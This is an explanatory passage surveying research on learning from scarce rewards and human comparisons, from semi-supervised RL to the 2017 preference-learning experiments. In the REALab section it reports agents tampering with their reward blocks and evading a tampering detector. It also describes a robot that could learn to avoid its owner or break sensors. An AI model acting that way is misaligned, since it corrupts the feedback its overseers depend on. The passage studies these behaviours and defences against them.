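In *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, Finn, Yu and colleagues (2016) studied the passive form of the problem, in which the agent doesn't choose which rewards it sees. They had in mind a robot that first learns in a laboratory, where instruments or a teacher can supply rewards, and then keeps learning in the outside world without them. They called their method the first practical one for semi-supervised reinforcement learning with large neural networks, and credited the idea to Christiano and to Amodei and colleagues.

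Their agent first learns the task by ordinary reinforcement learning in the settings with rewards, and records its own behaviour there. It then moves to the settings without rewards and works out what reward would explain the recorded behaviour. This is inverse reinforcement learning, which researchers usually apply to demonstrations by human experts. It assumes that the probability of a run $\tau$ rises with its total reward $R(\tau)$:

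$$p(\tau)=\frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{Z}$$

$Z$ is the sum of $e^{R}$ over all possible runs, and a run that earns one more unit of reward is about 2.7 times as likely. The agent adjusts its reward model to make the recorded runs as probable as it can. This requires estimating $Z$, which the agent does using its runs in the new settings. If the agent is running into the wall there, the model learns to rate that below the recorded successes. The agent then trains on the updated model, produces new runs, and repeats the process.

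The experiments used four simulated tasks. In the first, a point robot had to get round an obstacle that was 0.2 units high in the rewarded setting and 0.5 units high in the unrewarded one. In the second, a two-jointed arm with up to a hundred times the mass it had in the rewarded settings had to reach a target. In the third, the arm had to find targets in a camera image over a wider area. In the fourth, a running robot called the half-cheetah had to jump a 0.5-metre wall in a tenth of normal gravity, after earning rewards only for a 0.2-metre wall. The table gives success rates over a wide range of conditions.

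| Task | Rewarded settings only | Reward model fitted to labels | Finn and colleagues' method | True reward everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 65% | 29% | 79% | 36% |
| Arm, varying mass | 75% | 60% | 98% | 80% |
| Arm with camera | 69% | under 92% | 92% | 100% |
| Half-cheetah jump | 56% | 73% | 79% | 86% |

The first column shows the baseline that ignores unlabelled experience, and the new method beat it on every task. The second column shows the reward prediction that Amodei and colleagues had suggested. It did worse than the baseline on the obstacle task and the arm with varying mass. The reward model had never seen the new conditions, and nothing in its training corrected its errors there.

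On the obstacle task, agents that saw the true reward everywhere (last column) succeeded less than half as often as agents that inferred it. Finn and colleagues point to earlier work showing that the true reward isn't always the best one to learn from when trials are few. A learned reward can give more useful guidance on the way to the goal. The 2016 yardstick, an agent that sees every reward, is therefore not an upper limit on performance.

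The experiment was harder than the proposed one because none of the episodes with visible rewards included the high wall. If the experimenter reveals rewards on a random 10% of episodes, some of them will include the wall, and the agent can use those to check its predictions. The experiment was also easier because labels were more common. Across the four tasks, the agent saw its reward in between 16% and 45% of its training runs. The results are good evidence that unlabelled experience helps a skill carry over to new conditions, but weaker evidence that a handful of labels is enough.

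### A score that the agent can falsify

An Atari agent that could alter its displayed score would be tampering with its feedback. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, built a simulated world at DeepMind to study such tampering. In most simulations, the reward reaches the learning algorithm through a channel that the agent cannot tamper with. In REALab, the program represents the reward as the distance between two blocks in the world, and the algorithm reads it from there. The agent can push or carry the blocks like any other object. Moving one block spoils the next reading, while moving the other spoils all later ones.

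Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, trained agents to collect apples in this world. Small apples were worth 1 point and a large one, behind a locked door, was worth 10. They counted an episode as tampering if the reading ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent ignored the apples, went straight to the blocks and carried them off. It tampered in 78% of episodes and earned an average of 1.0 true points, compared with 14.8 for an agent whose reward came through a secure channel.

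Punishing the agent for tampering didn't work either. The researchers trained a network to detect tampering, and it caught every case when tested on a separate, ordinary agent. They then used it to train a new agent, penalizing the agent and ending the episode early whenever the network detected tampering. The new agent learned to move between the two blocks, shifting each one slightly at a time. It tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% it did so without setting off the detector.

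Their method makes two changes. First, the agent learns from approval, a rating of how good an action is with all its later consequences taken into account. Because the rating already covers the future, the agent only has to pick the highest-rated action at each step, and it gains nothing by crossing the room to tamper later. The second change is decoupling, in which the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy at each step. It carries out one, asks the supervisor to rate the other, and trains only on that rating.

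Suppose a robot can either clean, which the supervisor rates 1, or press a button, which the supervisor rates 0 but which adds 10 to whatever rating arrives next. These are the ratings the robot would observe:

| | Robot cleans | Robot presses the button |
|---|---|---|
| It asks about cleaning | 1 | 11 |
| It asks about pressing | 0 | 10 |

An ordinary agent always receives feedback on the action it took, so it compares 1 for cleaning with 10 for pressing and learns to press. The decoupled agent sees all four combinations of action taken and action rated. Whichever action it takes, the rating for cleaning is 1 higher than the rating for pressing. Pressing the button inflates both ratings equally, so the agent gains nothing from it.

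The proof follows the same reasoning. If $k$ is the action the agent asks about, $\delta(s,k)$ its honest rating in situation $s$, and $c_{s'}$ the distortion in the situation $s'$ that results from the action it actually took, then a policy gradient method adjusts the policy by an amount proportional to

$$\big(\delta(s,k)+c_{s'}\big)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)$$

Because the agent draws $k$ independently, the expected contribution of the distortion is the average of $c_{s'}$ times the average of $\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)$. The second average is always zero because the action probabilities add up to 1, so only the honest ratings affect the expected policy update.

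In the apple task, the policy gradient version earned 13.7 points and tampered in 6% of episodes. The agent with a secure reward tampered at the same rate, presumably by accident, since it had no reason to touch the blocks. Most of the improvement over the ordinary agent came from approval alone, which reduced tampering to 18%. An agent trained on approval without decoupling collected apples as intended but would grab a block if one lay on its way, and decoupling removed the incentive to do so.

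The proof requires an action to distort all answers equally. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real settings, because an action might raise only the answers to questions about that action. If the robot's button added 10 only to answers about pressing, the bottom right entry would still be 10 but the top right would fall to 1. If the agent were equally likely to take either action, pressing would then average 5 and cleaning 1. The supervisor must also rate actions that the agent never carried out, which may be difficult for a person.

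Amodei and colleagues had imagined an agent that gets a few trustworthy rewards and learns from them when to distrust the display. The decoupled agent gets no trustworthy rewards and never learns that tampering is bad. It also gets a rating at each of roughly 100 million steps, from a network that the experimenters had trained on the true rewards. The experiment shows how to remove a motive for tampering when feedback is plentiful, but not whether this can be done when feedback is scarce.

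### A score that the agent has to seek out

*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) describes in general terms agents that must act to see their reward. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of a reinforcement learning task. The paper adds a second process, the monitor, which determines whether the agent sees the reward or a blank. The monitor has its own states, such as whether a sensor's battery is charged, and the agent can act on it, for example by pressing a button, which may carry a cost. The agent must maximise the sum of all rewards from the task and the monitor, including those it doesn't see. Paying $c$ to be certain of seeing the reward is the special case in which the monitor has one button that always works.

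Their example is a household robot whose owner is sometimes out. If the robot spills water while the owner is out, nobody scolds it, even though the spill is still bad. An agent that treats a missing reward as zero would learn that spilling is harmless when it is alone, and that it does better by avoiding its owner or breaking the sensors. A better agent learns a reward model and uses it to estimate the missing rewards. In small tasks, this approach provably leads to the best policy if the agent has some chance of seeing the reward for every action and the rewards it sees are true.

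An agent can fail to learn what rewards are worth if it never chooses to observe them. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) describes an agent with a small coin nearby and a large one further away. The agent sees what a coin is worth only after pressing a button, which carries a penalty. An optimistic agent assumes that both coins are as valuable as possible, so it takes the nearer one and never presses the button. Frequent feedback doesn't solve this problem. Even if every empty tile carries a visible penalty that grows with distance from the large coin, the agent takes the small coin because that ends the penalties sooner.

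Some rewards may never be visible. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) defines the best policy for this situation by its worst-case performance, and has the agent learn how the monitor works so that it can plan which rewards to observe.

In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) moved from tasks that fit in a table to ones that need neural networks. Their simulated robot waters eight plants on a grid of 100 squares, earning a point for watering a dry plant and losing one for watering a wet plant. With a learned reward model, the robot reached near-optimal policies even in settings that count as unsolvable in theory because some rewards are permanently hidden and could be anything. The neural network in effect assumes that the hidden reward for an unmonitored plant resembles the visible rewards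 for similar plants.

That assumption can be wrong, and the robot then learns to do harm where nobody is watching. For example, a robot that has been praised for watering ferns might overwater a cactus. To guard against this, Mohammedalamen and Bowling train several reward models and have the agent prepare for the most pessimistic one. This makes the agent cautious where the models disagree, but changes little where there is enough evidence for them to agree. The method still relies on visible rewards being true, so it doesn't address cases where the agent can falsify what the monitor reports.

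### The proposals and the experiments

None of these papers ran the simplest test that Amodei and colleagues proposed, in which an agent balances a pole and sees its reward in only a random tenth of episodes. Most changed the problem as well as the task, by hiding rewards in whole settings, charging the agent for them or supplying them in abundance. The closest experiments to Atari with scarce numerical feedback used people's ratings of an agent's behaviour. Uesato and colleagues cite systems that learned Atari Bowling and simple Minecraft levels from less than 15 minutes of human feedback. These systems also used a network that learned, without labels, to reconstruct what the agent saw.

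The table lists the 2016 proposals alongside the closest experiments. "None here" means only that these papers contain no direct test; other researchers may have run one.

| Proposed in 2016 | Closest experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pole or pendulum, reward on a random 10% of episodes | None here; Finn and colleagues hid rewards by setting on other control tasks | Success rose from 56–75% to 79–98% |
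| Atari with a few direct rewards and a displayed score | None here | |
| Atari without a displayed score, where the agent requests rewards | Krueger and colleagues and Schulze and Evans, on bandits and very small tasks | Near-optimal on the smallest tasks; a fixed rule won on longer ones |
| A displayed score that the agent can change | Uesato and colleagues, collecting apples | Tampering fell from 78% to 6% of episodes, with feedback at every step |
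| A score that the agent must act to see | Mohammedalamen and Bowling, watering plants | Near-optimal when visible rewards were a good guide to hidden ones |
| A sequence of rougher and rougher approximations | None here | |
| Robot locomotion or industrial control, with a person supplying rewards if possible | Finn and colleagues, with a computed reward; Christiano and colleagues in 2017, with human comparisons | With the computed reward, successful jumps rose from 56% to 79% |

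## Why ask people for comparisons instead of scores?

A person who gives rewards as numbers must invent a scale, remember it and keep to it throughout training, whereas a program applies the same rule every time. Most of the experiments on rare rewards avoided this difficulty by having a program supply the numbers. By 2017, other researchers had tried several ways of getting feedback from people, on tasks much smaller than Atari games.

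### Ratings and rankings before 2017

Knox and Stone (2009) asked for ratings in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. In their system, TAMER, a trainer watches an agent and presses one key to approve of what it just did and another to disapprove. The agent learns to predict the rating for each action in each situation, and takes the action with the highest prediction. It does not add up future ratings, because a trainer can consider where an action leads before rating it. The approval feedback that Uesato and colleagues later used against tampering follows the same reasoning.

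Nine people trained agents to play Tetris, and nineteen trained agents on "mountain car", a standard test in which a weak car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The Tetris agents cleared an average of 66 lines per game by their third game. The best methods without a trainer reached hundreds of thousands of lines per game, but only after thousands of games, and they learned nothing in the first hundred. In mountain car, the agent acted about every 0.15 seconds, too fast for anyone to rate single actions, so the program spread the feedback from each key press over the actions taken 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier.

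Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011), at Paris-Sud University, asked for rankings instead in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*. They had swarms of simple robots in mind, where people can recognise good behaviour without knowing what reward any single robot should get. The robot demonstrates a whole trajectory, and an expert judges whether it is better than the best one so far. From these judgements, the robot learns to score whole trajectories using a weighted sum of the time it spends in different sensor and motor states. They tested this on one robot in a maze and on two interacting robots.

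A second version, *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012), had the agent choose each demonstration by how much the expert's answer was likely to help it. The tasks were mountain car and a simulated cancer treatment, in which the agent sets a drug dose each month for a year. A program stood in for the expert, and in the cancer task it preferred whichever treatment ended with the lower sum of tumour size and toxicity. After about 15 rankings, the agent did as well as a method that had started from an expert's demonstration. *Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014) added a model of the user's mistakes and applied the method to simulated tasks and to a Nao, a small humanoid robot.

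Whole trajectories take a long time to watch. In 2012, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, proposed showing an expert pairs of short runs that start from the same state. The expert picks the run closer to the behaviour they have in mind. The agent learns which policies are probable given the answers, without learning a reward. In the tests, the expert was also a program, which compared the runs with a good policy it already had. The agent learned that policy in all four tasks: mountain car, balancing a pole, swinging a two-link robot into a handstand, and keeping a bicycle upright. Most runs lasted ten steps, and the largest policy had 100 parameters.

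Christiano and colleagues took their basic approach from *APRIL* and the use of short clips from Wilson and colleagues. Using clips of one to two seconds, they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group in less than ten times the human time. They also replaced the hand-built features with neural networks and the simulated experts with paid contractors.

### What a comparison gives and what it costs

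Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves, though they had not studied this. Suppose a trainer gives a walking robot 7 out of 10 in the first hour for standing still without falling. Three hours later, the trainer gives 5 to a robot that walks with a limp. A model that treats both scores as if they were on the same scale will rate standing still above limping forward. If the trainer sees the two clips side by side, they will prefer the limping robot, and they don't need to remember how they scored earlier clips.

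A reward model can also combine comparisons made at different times. If people prefer clip B to clip A early in training and clip C to clip B later, the model can rank C above A although no one has compared them. Scores from several people are harder to combine, because one person may give a 7 to a clip that another would give a 5.

Christiano and colleagues reported that people found comparisons easier to give than scores in some domains. They also tested comparisons against scores in experiments, but measured how well the resulting agents performed rather than how consistently people answered. According to *Programming by Feedback*, comparisons are hard early in training, when everything the agent does may look equally hopeless, and near the end, when the behaviours may all be so good that people often choose the wrong one. Akrour's group also made the task harder in one respect by asking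 users to compare each new demonstration with their memory of the best earlier one.

The main drawback is that a comparison carries little information. A choice between "first" and "second" carries at most one bit, and only if the learner considered both answers equally likely. If the learner expected "first" with probability 0.73, the answer carries 0.84 bits on average. A score from 1 to 10 can carry up to 3.3 bits. Putting 1,000 clips in order requires at least 8,530 two-way answers in the worst case, since there are about $2^{8529}$ possible orders. Learning from comparisons is still practical because an agent needs only a rule that predicts which behaviour people will prefer, not the whole order, and it can apply that rule to clips people never saw.

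A comparison also leaves out the size of the difference. Someone who prefers a clean floor to one with a crumb on it gives the same answer as someone who prefers a clean floor to one covered in broken glass.

### From choices to rewards

To get rewards from choices, Christiano and colleagues used a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Give each clip a positive strength $w$, and suppose that a person chooses the first of two clips with a probability equal to its share of their combined strength:

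$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2)=\frac{w_1}{w_1+w_2}$$

Here $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ are the clips, or trajectory segments, and $\succ$ means that the person prefers the one on the left. Rewards can be negative but strengths cannot, so the model sets $w_i = e^{R_i}$, where $R_i$ is the sum of the predicted rewards over the steps of clip $i$. Dividing the top and bottom by $e^{R_1}$ gives

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2)=\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}}$$

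This is the logistic function of the difference in summed reward. It equals 0.5 when the sums are equal, and each extra unit of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

If the first clip's rewards add up to 3 and the second's to 2, the model predicts a person will choose the first with probability $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 0.73. People also make mistakes unrelated to how close the clips are, such as pressing the wrong key. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a person answers at random 10% of the time, which lowers the prediction to $0.9\times0.731+0.1\times0.5$, or about 0.71.

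The reward model trains on a set $D$ of recorded comparisons. Each record contains two clips and a pair of numbers, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, which are 1 and 0 if the person chose the first clip, 0 and 1 if they chose the second, and one half each if they called the clips equally good. Christiano and colleagues discarded a pair if the person could not compare the clips. Training adjusts the predicted rewards $\hat r$ to minimise the cross-entropy loss:

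$$\text{loss}(\hat r)=-\sum_{(\sigma^1,\sigma^2,\mu)\in D}\Big[\mu_1\log P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2)+\mu_2\log P(\sigma^2\succ\sigma^1)\Big]$$

If the predicted rewards sum to 3 for the first clip and 2 for the second, the plain model's loss is 0.31 when the person chooses the first clip and 1.31 when they choose the second. Training changes the rewards in proportion to how unexpected the choice was. It pushes the two sums apart with a strength of 0.27 if the person chose the first clip, and together with a strength of 0.73 if they chose the second.

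The 10% allowance matters most when the sums are far apart. If they differ by 10, the plain model gives the lower clip about a one in 22,000 chance of being chosen. If a contractor chose it by mistake, the loss would be 10, about as much as 32 ordinary answers with a loss of 0.31 each. With the allowance, that probability never falls below 5%, so no single mistake can produce a loss greater than 3.

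People compare whole clips, so the model has to learn from many pairs which steps determined their choices. If people keep rejecting clips in which a vase falls, whatever else happens in them, the model can reduce its loss by giving a falling vase a lower reward.

The model infers the size of a difference in reward from how consistently people choose, so it would learn less from perfectly consistent answers. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a choice between a safe action worth 0 and an even gamble between losing 10 and winning some other amount. Gambling is better on average if the win is worth 11, but worse if it is worth 9. In both cases, a person who always chooses the clip with more reward prefers the win to the safe result and the safe result to the loss, so even an infinite number of such answers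 can't show whether to gamble.

Answers that follow the logistic curve do contain this information. Suppose the rewards are a tenth as large, so that the loss is worth −1 and the win is worth either 1.1 or 0.9. People would then choose the win over the safe result 75% of the time if the win is worth 1.1 and 71% of the time if it is worth 0.9. The learner needs hundreds of comparisons to distinguish the two cases reliably.

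### A reward with no zero point

Suppose both clips last 25 steps and the reward model adds 5 to its prediction for every step. Each sum rises by 125, and the difference stays the same. In general, for clips of $k$ steps and a constant $c$,

$$(R_1+kc)-(R_2+kc)=R_1-R_2.$$

Adding the same constant to every reward therefore changes neither the predictions nor the total loss. The comparisons show which behaviour is better and by how much, but not where zero is, so Christiano and colleagues rescaled the learned rewards to have an average of zero and a constant spread.

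The missing zero point does no harm if every episode has the same length, because adding a constant to each step's reward changes every policy's total by the same amount. But if the agent can end an episode early, the constant can badly distort its behaviour. Knox and colleagues describe an agent that loses 1 point for each step it takes to reach a goal, so it does best to get there quickly. Adding 2 to every step turns the penalty into a 1-point bonus, and the agent then does best to avoid the goal forever. Both rewards fit comparisons between clips of equal length perfectly, but an office robot with the second reward would never finish cleaning. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason researchers often make all episodes in such experiments the same length.

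### Do people judge the reward or the decision?

The Bradley–Terry model also requires an assumption about what people base their choices on. Christiano and colleagues assumed it was the total reward collected during each clip. Knox and colleagues object that people also consider where the agent starts and where it ends up. In one of their examples, the first clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. In the second, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape. Only the second car has lost any reward by the end of its clip, so total reward favours the first clip, even though most people would probably prefer the second.

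They propose that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how much the agent's decisions cost compared with the best available ones. Let $V^*(s)$ be the most reward an agent can expect to collect from situation $s$ onwards. If actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=V^*(s_{\text{start}})-\big(R(\sigma)+V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big)$$

The regret model keeps the logistic function but applies it to the second clip's regret minus the first's. For example, suppose an agent loses 1 point per step on its way to a goal. In the first clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the second it takes two steps away. Both clips have a summed reward of −2, so the original model predicts an even split. The first clip has no regret, while the second has a regret of 4, for the two steps the agent wasted and the two it needs to get back. The regret model therefore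 predicts that people will choose the first clip 98% of the time.

Regret also changes when the zero point changes. When the penalty for each step becomes a bonus, walking away from the goal becomes the best decision, and the predicted preferences reverse. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons based on regret are enough to identify the best policies.

When paired clips start in the same state and run to the end of a task with predictable results, the two models agree. Wilson and colleagues used pairs with the same start but not the same end. Christiano and colleagues did not assume they could reset the system to an arbitrary state, so their paired clips generally started in different states. They acknowledged that this makes the clips harder to interpret.

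To test the models on people, Knox and colleagues recruited participants online and taught them to direct a delivery van around a grid of 100 squares. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars in the game, hitting a sheep lost 50, and each move cost a small amount. After removing people who misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants. The table gives each model's average loss on preferences that were not used to fit it. The last column converts that loss to a probability. A model that gave this probability to every answer the participants chose would have the same average loss.

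| Model of the person | Loss | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random | 0.69 | 50% |
| Responds to summed reward | 0.62 | 54% |
| Responds to regret | 0.57 | 57% |

Regret predicts the answers better, but neither model predicts them well. Part of the loss is unavoidable, because participants could also answer "same", and no model of this kind can achieve a loss below 0.69 on those answers.

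The regret model led to a near-optimal policy more often than the summed-reward model when there were roughly 20 to 90 preferences to learn from, but both models always did with several hundred or more. However, the researchers had collected some of the data specifically to help the summed-reward model. Without that data, it did worse than a van that moved at random.

This is good evidence that people consider more than the reward in a clip, but weaker evidence for the regret model in particular. The participants had learned the rules and the value of every outcome, and they could see the whole map. The regret model assumes that people recognise the best decision when they see it, and Knox and colleagues note that this is less true of people with less expertise. The amateur who criticises a chess computer's correct move is an example. The regret model also takes a lot of computation. $V^*$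 depends on the reward, so the learner has to work out the best possible behaviour again each time the reward model changes. Knox and colleagues used an approximation that suits small tasks with simple rewards.

In follow-up work, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines how much harm it does if people judge by regret but the learner wrongly assumes they judge by summed reward. The regret of a clip is the sum of the regrets of its steps, so the learner can fit people's answers perfectly by giving each step a reward equal to minus its regret. The best decisions then receive a reward of 0 and all others receive less. An agent that maximises this reward behaves as it should, and it gets immediate feedback on every mistake.

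But the learned reward still has no fixed zero point. In the walk to the goal, stepping away and back has a regret of 2, so if the model has added more than 1 to every step, the agent gains by going back and forth forever. The summed-reward model can therefore work well even when it misdescribes people, as long as the agent can't gain by making episodes longer.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) instead studies how to get people to answer in the way the model assumes. Knox and colleagues had already suspected that training or screen design could lead people to judge either outcomes or decisions. The 2025 paper accepts that regret fits human preferences better, but still gives two reasons to use summed reward: it is simpler to learn with, and much more research builds on it. The paper also cites a method that learns a policy directly from regret-based preferences,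 without recomputing $V^*$, and a 2024 result that the main method for training language models on human feedback follows from either assumption.

### When people disagree

Both models assume a single reward function and treat any answer that departs from it as random error. If 73% of people always prefer clip A and 27% always prefer clip B, their pooled answers look the same as those of one person who chooses A 73% of the time, and the model infers in both cases that A is better by 1 unit. *Programming by Feedback* allows for several users in one training run by letting the error rate vary over time, which in effect treats disagreement between users as a change in competence.

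With three or more behaviours, the model can score one behaviour above another that most people prefer. Suppose 55 people rank three behaviours A, B, C from best to worst, and 45 rank them B, C, A. Each person compares all three pairs.

| Pair | Choices for each | 
|---|---|
| A or B | A 55, B 45 |
| A or C | A 55, C 45 |
| B or C | B 100, C 0 |

In total, A wins 110 comparisons, B 145 and C 45. When every pair appears equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model predicts each behaviour's total wins correctly, so it ranks the behaviours by those totals. With C's reward set to 0, A gets about 0.99 and B about 1.52. The model therefore predicts that 63% of people will choose B over A, when only 45% did. An agent that trains on these rewards will learn B, although a majority preferred A to each of the others.

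B may be a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranked it last. But if C is left out, A wins. The result depends on which other behaviours are in the comparisons, and in reinforcement learning that depends on what the agent has been doing. The answers also don't show how much each person cares. The 45 people who put A last would make the same choices whether they found it slightly annoying or dangerous.

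Disagreement played little part in the van experiment because Knox and colleagues had told everyone what each outcome was worth. They excluded anyone who preferred hitting a sheep, assuming that person had misunderstood or wasn't paying attention. Developers can't use that test when people want different things from a system. They could record who gave each answer and fit a separate reward model to each group, but they would still have to decide how much weight to give each group when training a single policy.

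## How did simulated robots learn from human comparisons in 2017, and how well?

Researchers at OpenAI (Paul Christiano, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei) and DeepMind (Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg) published their experiments on learning from human comparisons in June 2017. Christiano and Amodei had helped write "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" a year earlier. The team wanted a method for tasks in which people can recognise good behaviour but can't demonstrate it or write down a reward for it. The method had to work with a small amount of feedback from non-experts.

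In 2017, researchers tested learning from human comparisons on simulated robots and Atari games. Most of these tasks came with a reward function, which the researchers hid from the agent and used to score it. Contractors supplied most of the feedback, following written instructions on what counted as good behaviour, so the experiments left little room for people to disagree about what the agent should do.

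### From two clips to a backflip

Hopper is a simulated robot that consists of one jointed leg. Its usual task is to hop forwards. Christiano and colleagues wanted it to do backflips, for which they had no reward function, so they ran three processes at the same time:

1. The robot acts in the simulator. The reward model predicts a reward for every step, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to earn more predicted reward.
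2. A program picks pairs of clips from the robot's behaviour and sends them to a person, who says which clip is better.
3. A training program refits the reward model to all the comparisons it has so far.

The processes all run at the same time, so the robot keeps practising on the current reward model while the person is deciding and switches to a new model as soon as one is ready.

Suppose the robot has begun to throw itself backwards but always lands on its side. One 1.5-second clip shows it turning halfway over and falling, and another shows it hopping on the spot. The person thinks half a turn is closer to a backflip and presses an arrow key to choose it. The reward model had predicted a total reward of 1 for the half turn and 2 for the hop, so the Bradley–Terry model, with its allowance for random mistakes, gave the person's choice a probability of only about 0.29. Refitting the reward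 model therefore raises the predicted reward for movements like the half turn and lowers it for hopping on the spot. The next time the robot throws itself backwards, it receives a higher predicted reward, and the learning algorithm makes that movement more likely. After more practice, some clips show three quarters of a turn, and the person can compare those with the half turns.

The robot gets a reward at every step, although the person has judged only a few moments of its behaviour. But the reward changes as the model learns, so a movement that was once rewarded highly may later get little reward. Christiano and colleagues chose policy gradient methods because other researchers had already used them successfully with changing rewards. For the robots they used trust region policy optimization, which limits how far each update can move the policy. This limit normally keeps the agent trying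 varied actions for long enough, but it may not when the reward keeps changing, so they added a small bonus for varied actions. This was the only setting of the learning algorithms that they adjusted.

### Three reward models

The system trained three reward models and averaged their predictions. Each model learned from its own random sample of the recorded comparisons. The sample was as large as the full record but drawn with replacement, so some comparisons appeared several times and others not at all. On average, such a sample misses about 37% of the comparisons ($1/e$). Christiano and colleagues held out that fraction to test each model. A model that does much worse on the held-out comparisons than on its training data has memorised answers instead of learning a rule. The researchers adjusted a penalty on large network weights to keep the held-out loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training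 loss.

Before averaging the three models' rewards, the program puts them on a common scale. Otherwise, a model whose rewards ranged over hundreds would outweigh one whose rewards ranged over tenths. Scale also affects the learning algorithm, because if all rewards became ten times as large, the fixed bonus for varied actions would matter only a tenth as much. The program therefore gives the rewards an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1 for the robots or 0.05 for the Atari games. With the smaller figure, Christiano and colleagues could keep the settings that already worked with real Atari scores.

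The program also uses the three models to choose which pairs of clips to show people. It draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it will show, has each model predict how likely a person is to prefer the first clip, and keeps the pairs whose predictions vary most. The table gives three hypothetical pairs.

| Pair | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.002 |
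| B | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.082 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The program would send pair B to the person and rank pair C last. None of the models can predict the answer for pair C, but all three predict that people would be evenly split between the clips, so another answer would probably improve the models little. Christiano and colleagues called this method a crude approximation. They would have preferred to estimate how useful each answer would be to the agent, as Krueger and colleagues had tried to do for rewards, but left that to future work.

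The timing of the questions matters as well. A reward model that starts out bad can teach the agent bad habits, so the agent needs a good one early. But if the person answers every question early, the model will know nothing about what the agent does later. As a compromise, the robot runs collected a quarter of their comparisons from an untrained policy at the start and then asked at a falling rate, proportional to

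$$\frac{2\times10^6}{T+2\times10^6}$$

after $T$ frames of training. The rate halves after 2 million frames and falls to a quarter after 6 million. The Atari runs began with 500 comparisons, and their rate took 5 million frames to halve. They also trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 comparisons, so that old clips of incompetent play did not outweigh new ones. With human contractors the schedule was approximate, because people worked at uneven speeds.

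### Removing the clues

In the standard version of Hopper, the episode ends when the robot falls over. An agent can learn from this even without a meaningful reward. Suppose every step earns 1 point, whatever the robot does. A robot that stays up for 1,000 steps earns 1,000 points, and one that falls after 50 steps earns 50, so the robot will learn to balance without any human feedback. This learning would make the feedback look more effective than it was.

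Christiano and colleagues therefore removed these endings from the robot tasks and added a penalty for falling to the true reward. An agent that learned from comparisons could learn about the penalty only from the answers. The Atari games still restarted after a loss, but the agent received no signal that a life or an episode had ended. Fixed-length episodes also avoid the problem of a reward with no zero point, though Christiano and colleagues cited only the leaked information as their reason.

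The researchers covered the on-screen score with a black rectangle in all seven Atari games, since an agent could have inferred its reward from the digits. They also hid the count of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in the racing game Enduro.

Christiano and colleagues also made the robot tasks easier to teach by changing the reward. The standard rewards subtract points when a robot uses strong forces in its joints, and they dropped this penalty because a person watching a clip can't see those forces. The remaining reward depended on positions and movements, nearly all of which a viewer could see.

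### Eight robot tasks

The robot tasks came from OpenAI Gym. In five of them a robot had to move, usually to the right and as fast as possible. The robots were Hopper, a two-legged walker, a swimmer, the half-cheetah and a four-legged robot called Ant. In the others, an arm had to reach a target, and a cart had to balance one pole or two linked poles.

For each task, one agent learned from 700 human comparisons. Other agents learned from 350, 700 or 1,400 synthetic comparisons, in which a program always chose the clip with more true reward. The rest received the true reward at every step.

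The contractors' instructions described each goal in a sentence or two. For Hopper, the robot's centre should move to the right, with height breaking ties. The instructions also told contractors to "only decide on events you actually witness in the clip" and, for Atari games, to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. These rules matched the summed-reward model's assumption that people judge clips by what happens in them. They also discouraged the kind of judgement that the van experiment later found when people chose more freely.

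Agents trained on 700 comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward in all eight tasks, although their training was less stable. Depending on the task, human answers were between half as efficient and equally as efficient as synthetic answers, which came from a program that never makes a mistake. At four seconds each, 700 human answers take about 47 minutes to give.

On Ant, people did better than the program. The instructions told contractors to prefer a robot that was standing upright and to use speed only to break ties. The true reward also included a hand-written bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful than the contractors' preference.

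Agents trained with 1,400 synthetic comparisons did slightly better than agents that saw the true reward, which Christiano and colleagues had not expected. They suggested that the learned reward might be better shaped, meaning that it gives the agent more guidance on the way to the goal. A comparison shows only which clip was better as a whole, so a reward model also rewards movements that usually come just before a reward. An agent rewarded for pushing off from the ground has less to work out than one rewarded only once it moves forward.

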